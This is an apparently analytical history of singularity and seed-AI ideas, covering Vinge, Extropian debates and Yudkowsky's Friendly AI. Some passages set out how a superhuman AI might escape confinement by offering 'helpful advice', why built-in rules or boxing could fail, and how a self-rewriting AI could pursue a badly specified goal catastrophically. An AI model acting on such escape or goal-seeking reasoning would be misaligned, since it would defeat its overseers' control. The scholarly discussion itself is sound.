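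Vinge first called these consequences a "singularity" in 1982, at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In Wired (2012), he recalled that the panel included Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. Vinge also met Hans Moravec there. According to *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, a 2008 interview, Moravec "already knew all this" and agreed with everything except the word "singularity".

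Vinge's first published piece on the subject was a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column's central passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought this already troubled science fiction writers, because anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

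The passage doesn't name Good or use his argument that intelligent machines would design better ones. In it, the future becomes unknowable as soon as something cleverer than people exists, whether or not it builds a successor. *Omni* had published an interview with Good four years earlier, so Vinge could have come across him there, but he never mentioned the interview when he described how he got the idea.

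### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge did remember Good from the 1960s, but for a different idea, the "Meta-Golden Rule". In his 1993 essay, *The coming technological singularity*, he credits Good with the rule and paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." In the notes, he asks for help finding where Good proposed it, since he had only a "clear recollection" of hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. People on the internet had pointed him to G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley, who wrote about the laws that might govern relations with extraterrestrials. Ten years later, when Vinge added comments to a revised text of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he still hadn't found the reference.

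So Vinge may have known Good's name for decades before he read the paper. He remembered hearing about the rule, not reading Good, and after thirty years he could have credited it to the wrong person.

His other recollections suggest that he read the paper around 1992. Vinge told *Locus* in 2001 that in the 1993 essay he "also tried to look at precursors". He told Blaschke that he had "discovered" that Good had done "a very clear-cut job with these ideas", which sounds as if he came across the paper after working out the ideas himself. He also said that people who think about technical progress run into the idea "for the most part independently".

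By March 1993 Vinge had looked beyond the famous paragraph in Good's paper. His quotation uses an ellipsis to join that paragraph to Good's forecast for the twentieth century, which comes 45 pages later.

### Four routes and a deadline

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *The coming technological singularity* lists four ways in which this could happen:

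- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Good's paragraph covers only the first route. Vinge thought that having several routes was another reason for confidence, but this depends on how independent they are. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent, but if they all succeed or fail together, it is still 30 per cent. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. Because of this shared dependence, having four routes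 improves the chance of success by less than it seems to.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept this range in his 2003 comments.

Vinge expected progress to speed up once superhuman intelligence was driving it, and saw no reason why this progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Good's paragraph describes the same explosion but makes no claim about timing. Vinge supported his claim with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests a design through the survival or death of animals, while people can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals.

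The analogy makes a large acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show how the gaps between successive machines would shrink. If each machine takes half as long to design as the one before, and the first takes a year, then infinitely many arrive within two years. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the number of machines never becomes infinite in a finite time. But about 12,000 would still arrive in the first ten years, so the difference would hardly matter to the people living through it. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge explained that his singularity was "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He chose the word for a point where the rules change and prediction gets harder.

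Like Good's argument, the calculation assumes that there is always a better machine to design. In 1993 Vinge considered how this assumption could fail. At a workshop the previous August, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that in that case hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the runaway would never start.

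In 2003 Vinge wrote that he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity. People might get the hardware and never manage to organise it into anything superhuman. He summed this up in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law":

maximum effectiveness of software ∝ log (effectiveness of the hardware)

Under this law, multiplying the power of a computer by a thousand always adds the same amount to what its software can do. If hardware went from a million units of power to a trillion, software would only become twice as capable. Good's ultraintelligent machine could then keep designing better hardware forever without causing much of an intelligence explosion. Vinge gave no evidence for the law, but it's one of the clearest statements of what would have to be true for Good to be wrong.

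### Von Neumann's singularity

Vinge found that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used the word "singularity" before him. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, people's lives could no longer go on in their familiar form.

Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, without superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential, because without it progress would only produce a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Ulam's sentence supports this reading, since it mentions only technology and changes in how people live. Von Neumann had also said in 1949 that automata might build ever more complex automata, but Ulam's sentence does not refer to that idea. The sentence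 is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation, and it is too short to settle what von Neumann had in mind.

*The coming technological singularity* cites three works of fiction and Vinge's *Omni* column to trace how the idea spread between Good's paper and 1993. The fiction consists of Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!", a 1966 novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983). Vinge cites Moravec's and Drexler's books elsewhere in the essay but doesn't mention Solomonoff's equations. He thought science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the idea's effect, because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do.

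### "The essence of the runaway"

Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but did "not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

This is a fair judgement of the 1965 paper. Good wrote there that the machine's value might be negative, but he didn't say why. He discussed the dangers in 1959 and 1970, but Vinge cites neither piece. The comparison with rabbits is less convincing, because rabbits did not build people or choose what people would want, whereas Good hoped people would give the intelligent machines they built the aim of serving human beings.

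Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines physically or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this proposal "I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with a dose of caution", and argued against both methods of control.

Vinge argues against physical confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thinks the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" over a few years of the prisoner's time that would incidentally lead to freedom. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters.

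The difference in speed gives the prisoner more time to think between messages, but not more messages. A prisoner who knows little about the masters can't test a plan without waiting for them to respond at their own speed. The masters could also ask only narrow questions or throw away most of the answers. But then they would lose most of the benefit of having the machine, which is probably the stronger reason to doubt confinement. People would build such a machine for its advice, and some of the most valuable advice would be too clever for them to check.

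Vinge argued against built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This assumes that safety rules would greatly reduce a machine's ability, which Vinge offered only as his opinion. He also considered only rules that hold a machine back. A machine that wanted to serve people, as Good proposed in 1959, might not need such rules, and its aim needn't make it any less capable. Vinge found this prospect attractive, and imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, able to satisfy every safe wish in a thousandth of its time. But he treated it as a dream, and didn't ask how anyone might give a machine the right wishes.

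### If it can happen, it will

Competition is also why Vinge thought nobody could stop the singularity. He argued that all advances in automation bring such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result.

Good's 1965 argument explained what would happen if somebody built the machine, and Vinge added the claim that competition would lead somebody to build it. Moravec had also argued from competition in 1978, so the idea was hardly new in 1993. Good came to a similar view in his biographical note of 1998, though nothing in the published passage suggests that he had read Vinge.

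As a general rule, Vinge's claim is too strong. Most of the countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 seem to have complied with it, though the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme. Whether a ban on superhuman machines would hold depends on how easily countries could detect cheating and how much a single cheat could gain. Vinge thought the gain could be everything, so his conclusion is easier to accept for superhuman machines than for automation in general.

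In his 2003 comments, Vinge described what he called the most nightmarish version, in which two countries race each other to superhuman power. Decades' worth of espionage might take place in the last few hours of the race, and people might surrender all control to some very destructive goals. In Good's 1962 account, by contrast, the rival machines were supposed to make peace.

### Amplified people and faster dogs

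Good expected people and computers to do the best intellectual work together until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge thought such partnerships could themselves become superhuman, and that this would very likely be much easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing human beings. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

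Most of the projects Vinge suggested were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, designing interfaces that people could use away from a desk, and treating the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. The more ambitious ones included direct links to the brain. He thought a link of even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that one through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second.

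Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge conceded that people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness. A mind built from scratch might be more benign. Good's condition that the machine be docile makes little sense for an amplified person, who already has motives that nobody can choose.

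Vinge also divided superhuman minds into two kinds. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human mind running faster, like the prisoner in the house. A "strongly superhuman" mind is better in some way besides speed. To explain the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would ever gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Good's definition doesn't separate the two kinds. A person's mind running a million times faster would far surpass everybody in what it could do in a day, but might never have a thought that people couldn't have.

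Vinge believed that most speculation was about weak superhumanity and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future. A strongly superhuman mind might copy parts of itself, merge with others, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. He concluded that such a world would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", so he doubted that Good's question of whether the machine's value would be positive or negative would still apply. Yet he had earlier called the prospects for people "pretty bad". He thought human extinction was possible and perhaps not the scariest outcome. Minds about as clever as ours might survive as components in larger systems, doing only signal processing.

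Here Vinge brought in the Meta-Golden Rule. People have a reason to treat their equals well, because equals can return the favour. A superior mind has no such reason to be kind to inferiors, and Vinge admitted that the payoff is hard to state. He thought that if people managed to follow the rule towards those below them, it might at least suggest that such kindness was plausible elsewhere in the universe.

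### What can anyone predict?

Good had touched on unpredictability when he declined to guess how later machines would work. Vinge made it central to his argument and extended it to everything after the singularity, which he defined in 1993 as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He was firmer in Wired's interview *Singular Visionary*, which Elon University dates to 1995, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

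In September 1998 members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, argued about this for two weeks. In a selection of their posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), Hal Finney objects to comparing people facing superhuman minds to insects facing people. Insects don't understand people, but they predict the few things about us that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict simple facts about their successors. Vinge's own argument requires some prediction of this kind, because he relied on competition to predict which machines people would build.

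Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, asked why Vinge expected such fast change. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, and he objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had since become vastly faster without speeding up progress much. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to make a difference. Hanson answered that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its present rate, the economy might double every two years. That growth, about 41 per cent a year, would be astonishing, but he wasn't sure it was as fast as Vinge expected.

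Vinge replied on 16 September by reducing his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The transition might be a "hard takeoff" or a "soft takeoff", or might never happen. In his 2003 comments he said that a hard takeoff would last a few hundred hours and a soft one decades or more.

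He then ranked the possibilities, from most to least likely:

1. a very hard takeoff from networks of many small processors
2. no singularity, because nobody learns to manage complex software
3. intelligence amplification, which he thought equally likely as "Metaman", the idea that people and their technology are growing into a single superorganism

A separate AI, the only route in Good's argument, isn't among them.

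Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about dates and speeds, but they were not part of the concept and Vinge wouldn't defend them. This is a little harsh, since Vinge did give a reason for expecting speed in his 1993 essay, the comparison with natural selection. But Hanson was right that Vinge's two claims contain no argument for an explosion. In 1993 Vinge had called both superhumanity and the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, in different places. By 1998 he had dropped the runaway, the part he shared with Good, from his summary.

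Hanson thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another member of the list, had come closest to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky supposed that computers would speed up the research that makes computers faster. Hanson doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the time hardware took to improve. Finney and colleagues include Yudkowsky's reply that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument.

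Michael Lorrey suggested that the singularity was only a horizon, which would recede as people became cleverer and could see further. Vinge partly agreed three days later. He wrote that people who became superhuman might well experience it as a horizon, but that the change could be like the one from an embryo to a child, too large to describe as the same person moving along. By 2005 he claimed only that what comes after the singularity is "less knowable/predictable" than what came after earlier advances, which is much easier to defend than "completely unknowable".

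### Copies of the essay

A notice at the top of the essay allowed anyone to copy or translate the whole text if they kept the notice with it. NASA put the essay on its technical reports server. *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine of technology and alternative culture, printed a revised version in its Winter 1993 issue. The guest editor wrote in his introduction to *Technological Singularity* (1993) that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), so he had asked Vinge for something on it.

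When Vinge revised the essay, he cut the Meta-Golden Rule and the remark that Drexler's confined machine was Good's machine "with a dose of caution". He kept the long quotation from Good and his own verdict on it. The revised text appeared on Moravec's website, and Kurzweil put a copy of the essay on his. Vinge also heard of translations into Belarusian and Punjabi.

Anyone with a modem could therefore read Good's argument for free, including his condition that the machine be docile. The quotation leaves out the paper's opening sentence about human survival and Good's doubt about whether the machine's value would be positive. Readers who knew Good only through Vinge would have had little reason to think he worried about the outcome beyond asking for a docile machine.

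## How did Yudkowsky arrive at recursive self-improvement and seed AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the subject as a teenager, through Vinge. He put his first essay about it, "Staring into the Singularity", on the web in early 1996, when he was sixteen. The essay was about computers that speed up the design of faster computers. By 1998 he was more interested in recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, and he called an AI built to do this a seed AI.

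### What he had read

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library. Until then he had wanted to live inside a computer and build his own planet. On page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." His essay came out a few months later, so he probably read the book in the second half of 1995.

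The sentence he remembered is about prediction and doesn't mention machines improving machines. He credited that idea to others in a December 1999 post to the list, *Whose fault are the infinities?* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He wrote that Vinge had discussed the effect of greater intelligence on the ability to increase intelligence "as far back as" the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), "and I.J. Good before that". He asked whether he had at least been the first to suggest that the process might go to infinity, but Solomonoff had already published equations in 1985 that reached infinity on a definite date.

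Yudkowsky therefore knew of Good by the end of 1999, and he may have known of him much earlier. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The coming technological singularity*, quotes Good's paragraph and had been available for almost three years when Yudkowsky wrote his own essay. Vinge also expected the gaps between successive machines to shrink, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument without the numbers. In 1998, Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* listed Good among the people invited to a debate that Yudkowsky joined, though none of the fifteen selected posts from the mailing list is by Good.

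Yudkowsky probably took the idea of feedback from Vinge, first read Good in a quotation, and worked out the numbers himself. He knew how easily people in these debates felt that they had invented the ideas. Finney and colleagues include a mock-biblical history that he posted in September 1998, in which the singularity appears to one thinker after another and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it".

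### Two years, one year, six months

"Staring into the Singularity" opens by asking what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs do the research. In the next few lines, reproduced in Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Yudkowsky twice makes the familiar doubling rule more precise. Speed doubles first every two years of work, and then every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them.

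The last version makes no difference while the researchers are human. But a researcher running on a computer that has become twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. The first doubling after AIs reach human level takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The first *n* doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. Ten doublings, which make the computers about a thousand times as fast, finish roughly a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. Infinitely many more fit into that day and a half. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Leitl (1996), an early critic on the list, quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that computer power goes to infinity "four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

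The lines Papworth copied give 2021 as the year of human equivalence, while a version Hanson quoted in 1998 gives a date around 2035. The fourteen-year gap is seven doublings, so a 128-fold higher estimate of the brain's processing power would be enough to explain it.

The sum depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work, however fast the computers already are. Suppose that each one takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The researchers are also twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes *r*/2 times as long as the last:

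2 + 2(*r*/2) + 2(*r*/2)² + … = 4/(2 − *r*), if *r* is less than 2

- If *r* is 1, the total is 4 years, as in Yudkowsky's example.
- If *r* is 1.5, it is 8 years.
- If *r* is 1.9, it is 40 years.
- If *r* is 2, every doubling takes two years for ever, which is just the ordinary growth that the example started with.
- If *r* is 3, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 years and so on, and progress slows down.

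So speed still becomes infinite in a finite time if each doubling takes more work than the last, as long as it takes less than twice as much. This weakens one of Hanson's objections. He pointed out that humanity had tripled since 1930 without computers improving correspondingly faster, and suspected that the same was true of the number of people in hardware research, though he had to ask the list for figures. If he was right, *r* was above 1. But if the research workforce had grown by 7 per cent a year while speeds kept doubling every two years, each doubling would have used about 1.14 times as much work as the last, and the whole series would take 4.7 years instead of 4. The workforce would have had to grow by 41 per cent a year for *r* to reach 2.

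Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, had a better objection. Yudkowsky had called the two-year doubling the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan replied that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback was already running and had produced steady doublings. He didn't see why the next step would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

One possible answer is that people would still limit the pace. If they do a quarter of the work, each doubling will take at least six months however fast the computers are. This limit disappears only when machines do all the work. Even then, manufacturing would take time. If each new generation of chips takes a month to make, speed can double at most once a month, so it never becomes infinite and there is no mathematical singularity. But speed would still increase about four thousandfold a year, which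 is not much less alarming.

Leitl also doubted the starting point. He thought that computing had already reached a "saturation zone", with memory hardly getting faster, and complained that his home computer from two generations earlier had started up in about a second. He added that a mathematical singularity differs from Vinge's, which he called "a mental, fuzzy picture".

Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the series as a forecast. In September 1998 he wrote that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong, and he told Hanson that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. His main objection was that the example made the machines faster but not smarter. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the rule that computing power doubles at regular intervals.

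Yudkowsky eventually rejected the dates too. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay from December 2021, he argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI needs given that knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend. As a teenager, he had used that trend and an estimate of the brain's computing power to arrive at 2021.

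### An AI that understands its own code

Seed AI began as an answer to Max More, a philosopher prominent among the Extropians. More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but doubted that it would immediately lead to drastically superhuman AI. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He started listing the features of a self-improving AI that would affect whether More was right, then decided that the list should be a separate document. Yudkowsky (1998) announced the document on 7 September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, when it was about half finished and 210 kilobytes long.

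Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, claims to have invented the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The process goes like this:

1. Programmers write an AI that is less intelligent than a person but can examine and change its own program.
2. The AI improves the program and becomes more intelligent.
3. It uses the extra intelligence to find improvements that it couldn't find before, and repeats the process.
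4. It goes on until it either reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, with which it could build more hardware quickly.

The second step depends on what the AI knows about itself. With a little knowledge, it can speed up the calculations it already does, but to give itself a new ability, it has to know what its parts are for and how they work together. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky expects the process to get stuck mainly at this point. Lenat's program Eurisko was a precedent. Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI, but it could not program itself to deal with new subjects.

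He thought a well-designed AI would get past this point because it could have a sense that people lack. Much of the human brain is devoted to vision, so we see at once that a chair is upside down. We have nothing similar for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter and wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex" that would let it perceive a program as directly as we perceive a chair.

### When do the improvements sustain themselves?

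Yudkowsky described the feedback in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware available to the AI, and efficiency is how well its program uses that hardware. Together they determine the AI's intelligence. A more intelligent AI can make its program more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again, even if the hardware stays the same.

Whether an AI can keep improving itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose an improvement that adds one unit of intelligence enables the AI to find another that adds *k* units, which leads to one that adds *k*² units, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *k*), which is two units when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the level at which the gains start to sustain themselves the "Transcend Point".

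Good's 1965 argument depends on the same condition, though he didn't state it. Yudkowsky did, and he allowed that it might fail. But he couldn't measure *k*, and it could change over time. It might fall as the AI used up the easy improvements, or rise when the AI came to understand its own architecture. He expected both, with the AI getting stuck for a while and then making a "sharp snap upwards" that would start below human level and quickly pass it.

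In Yudkowsky's stronger version of More's objection, nearly all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps something makes it hard for any mind to go further, and AIs would stop there too. He replied that people have never tried what a seed AI would do. Genes determine the brain's architecture and a low-level process wires up the neurons, so a person who becomes cleverer can't use the extra intelligence to redesign the brain. This is a good reason not to treat human intelligence as a natural stopping point, but it also means that human history provides no example of recursive self-improvement working.

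His second reply was that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level, because it would also have the speed and accuracy of a computer. He imagined combining the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a particular square, black out for a fraction of a second while the computer examined a million moves, and wake up knowing the answer.

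The hardware might matter as much as the program. Yudkowsky considered two cases:

- The first seed AI is so clumsy that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it later becomes as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence takes up only 1 per cent of the hardware, and the rest is available for becoming more intelligent.
- The programmers are so skilful that the AI reaches human level on a tenth of a brain's computing power. It may then have no spare hardware and no obvious inefficiencies to remove, and could stay at human level while computers double in power two or three times. He thought it would break through within ten years.

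An inefficient first version of a seed AI would be more likely to leap far ahead of people, because it would have more room to improve. This point about sudden change is useful and doesn't depend on the rest of Yudkowsky's design.

Yudkowsky described *Singularity Analysis* as a series of educated guesses, but he was far less cautious later that month in his reply to Hanson. He thought that with hardware equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. His reason for believing in it was "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

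### How this differs from Good's machine

Good's 1965 argument starts with a machine that far surpasses every human. Yudkowsky starts with one that is worse than people at most things, so he has to explain how it could become ultraintelligent, a stage that Good could skip. But people have to build much less before self-improvement begins, because the first machine doesn't need to reach human level.

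Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reports the objection that a system would need more than human ability to "get the ball rolling", which would make the idea a kind of Catch-22. Human experts had tried for decades to make AI programs more intelligent, with limited success, so it's hard to see how a program less capable than the experts could do it. Yudkowsky would have to answer that intelligence is uneven, so a program could be hopeless at conversation and still be very good with code. That may be true, but its programmers would then have to give it most of the ability it needs before it could contribute much.

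A seed AI also differs from Good's machine in that it rewrites itself instead of designing successors. Somebody has to build each new machine before it can design the next one, but new code can run as soon as the AI has written it, so manufacturing doesn't limit the process until the AI needs more hardware. Yudkowsky's version could therefore improve much faster than Good's in its early stages, leaving people less time to notice and react.

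Good had come closer to seed AI with his egotistical machine, which improves itself instead of building a successor. He came closer still in 1951, when he wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold between being inferior and superior to a man "if the machine could do its own programming". Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes this remark. Yudkowsky is unlikely to have seen the remark in the 1990s, since it was in an old volume of a statistical journal.

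Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that Good's phrase referred to a sufficiently smart AI being able to rewrite itself. That fits the 1951 remark and the egotistical machine quite well, but in the famous paragraph the machine designs other machines. Readers who learned of Good through Yudkowsky could easily have thought that Good had described a seed AI.

### An institute to beat nanotechnology

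In June 1999 someone asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building his seed AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that building it was his goal in life, but that he first had to make sure there would be an internet capable of running it and enough programmers to write it.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), which might kill everyone. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, the critic Burkhead (1999) quotes his estimates from March of that year. Yudkowsky's most realistic date for a seed AI reaching superhuman intelligence was 2020, and he expected the war before 2015. Most optimistically, his own project might succeed in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. In both cases the AI would be too late, so the only hope was to build it sooner.

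In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005. He proposed that volunteers write the core of an AI as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve. Companies would use it to find bugs and make programming cheaper, and their profits would pay for better versions. Eventually a small group would run what he called the Last Program on rented supercomputers. A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would raise money and coordinate the effort.

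In the plan, Yudkowsky treated opposition mainly as a practical problem. He wanted supercomputer companies that either believed in the project or were willing to overlook it, and politicians who didn't interfere. He wrote that supporters should be prepared to fight regulation of AI, and to evade it if they lost. This makes some sense if the alternative is a war that kills everybody, but only if the AI is safe. He said little about that in the opening sections.

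On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins), according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He then added a note to his plan, in which he wrote that much of it was obsolete. The institute would use a private research team instead of open-source volunteers, and it might not need an AI industry, because he now understood seed AI better and might be able to build it with fewer resources.

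He meant the theory in a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky (2000) had introduced it in May, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He developed it further in "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001), and later settled on describing the mind in five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A seed AI would need to understand all five to improve itself, and one of its senses could be for code.

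An announcement from the Singularity Institute describes seed AI as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation chaired by Drexler, published it as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the singularity directly, but it never built a seed AI. The announcement also mentions Friendly AI, which came to matter more than seed AI.

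### From any goals to friendly ones

Yudkowsky at first saw little need to give an AI the right goals. One section of "Coding a Transhuman AI" was titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, expected that he and a fellow list member, given enough superintelligence, would arrive at "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". If moral questions have true answers, and any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them and act on them, programmers hardly need to worry about an AI's first goals. In the same post, he also mentioned that superintelligences might be sensitive to their starting points.

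In September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that superintelligent machines would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought it might even be right for humanity to die creating something greater, and wrote that his dedication to the singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of the darker outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. In blog posts from 2008 he harshly criticized his early belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically do what was right.

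By June 2001 he was treating the AI's goals as a separate problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and don't harm them, by AIs advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because a self-improving AI would outgrow both. He also thought it safest to assume that nobody could constrain the AI by force, so its friendliness would have to come from its goals.

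A seed AI makes this harder because it can rewrite the part of its program that contains its goals. Suppose each major rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of damaging those goals. After a hundred rewrites, the chance that they are still intact is only about 37 per cent. Testing the first version thoroughly wouldn't help much, so the goals have to make the AI careful about changing them. An AI that wants to help people has a reason to reject a change that would make it indifferent to them, since the new version would help them less. The aim also stayed fixed in Good's 1959 account of learning.

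But a fixed goal is dangerous if the programmers describe it badly. Yudkowsky mentions a sceptic's example in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the whole Solar System into computers to work on it. Preserving that goal perfectly through a hundred rewrites of the AI would increase the danger.

He therefore wanted the AI to treat its instructions as evidence of what the programmers intended. He explained part of the idea with an imaginary planet where people argue bitterly about which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of the traffic should aim to prevent accidents and find out which side is safer. It shouldn't have "drive on the right" as a goal, even if its programmers believe in it. Yudkowsky extended this to the programmers' whole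 idea of friendliness. If a later researcher showed that they had taken the wrong approach, an ideal Friendly AI would understand the criticism and redesign itself accordingly.

Yudkowsky's aim was more ambitious than Good's proviso that the machine be docile, because he wanted a machine that would still do the right thing if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. It is also harder to check whether such a machine works, because the programmers who made the mistake would have to judge whether the AI had corrected it or made one of its own.

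Yudkowsky noticed a related trade-off, that an AI open to philosophical argument might have a more fragile morality. He answered the Riemann example by arguing that people recognise the disaster because they have complicated inner standards of friendliness, and that an AI that fully understood those standards might not need any compromises. But an AI could understand people's standards without caring about them, which is also the weakness in Good's 1982 paper on ethical machines. A seed AI would also start out less intelligent than a person, so it would have to care about human intentions, and keep caring through its first rewrites, before it was clever enough to understand them.

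## Is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns the same idea as Good's?

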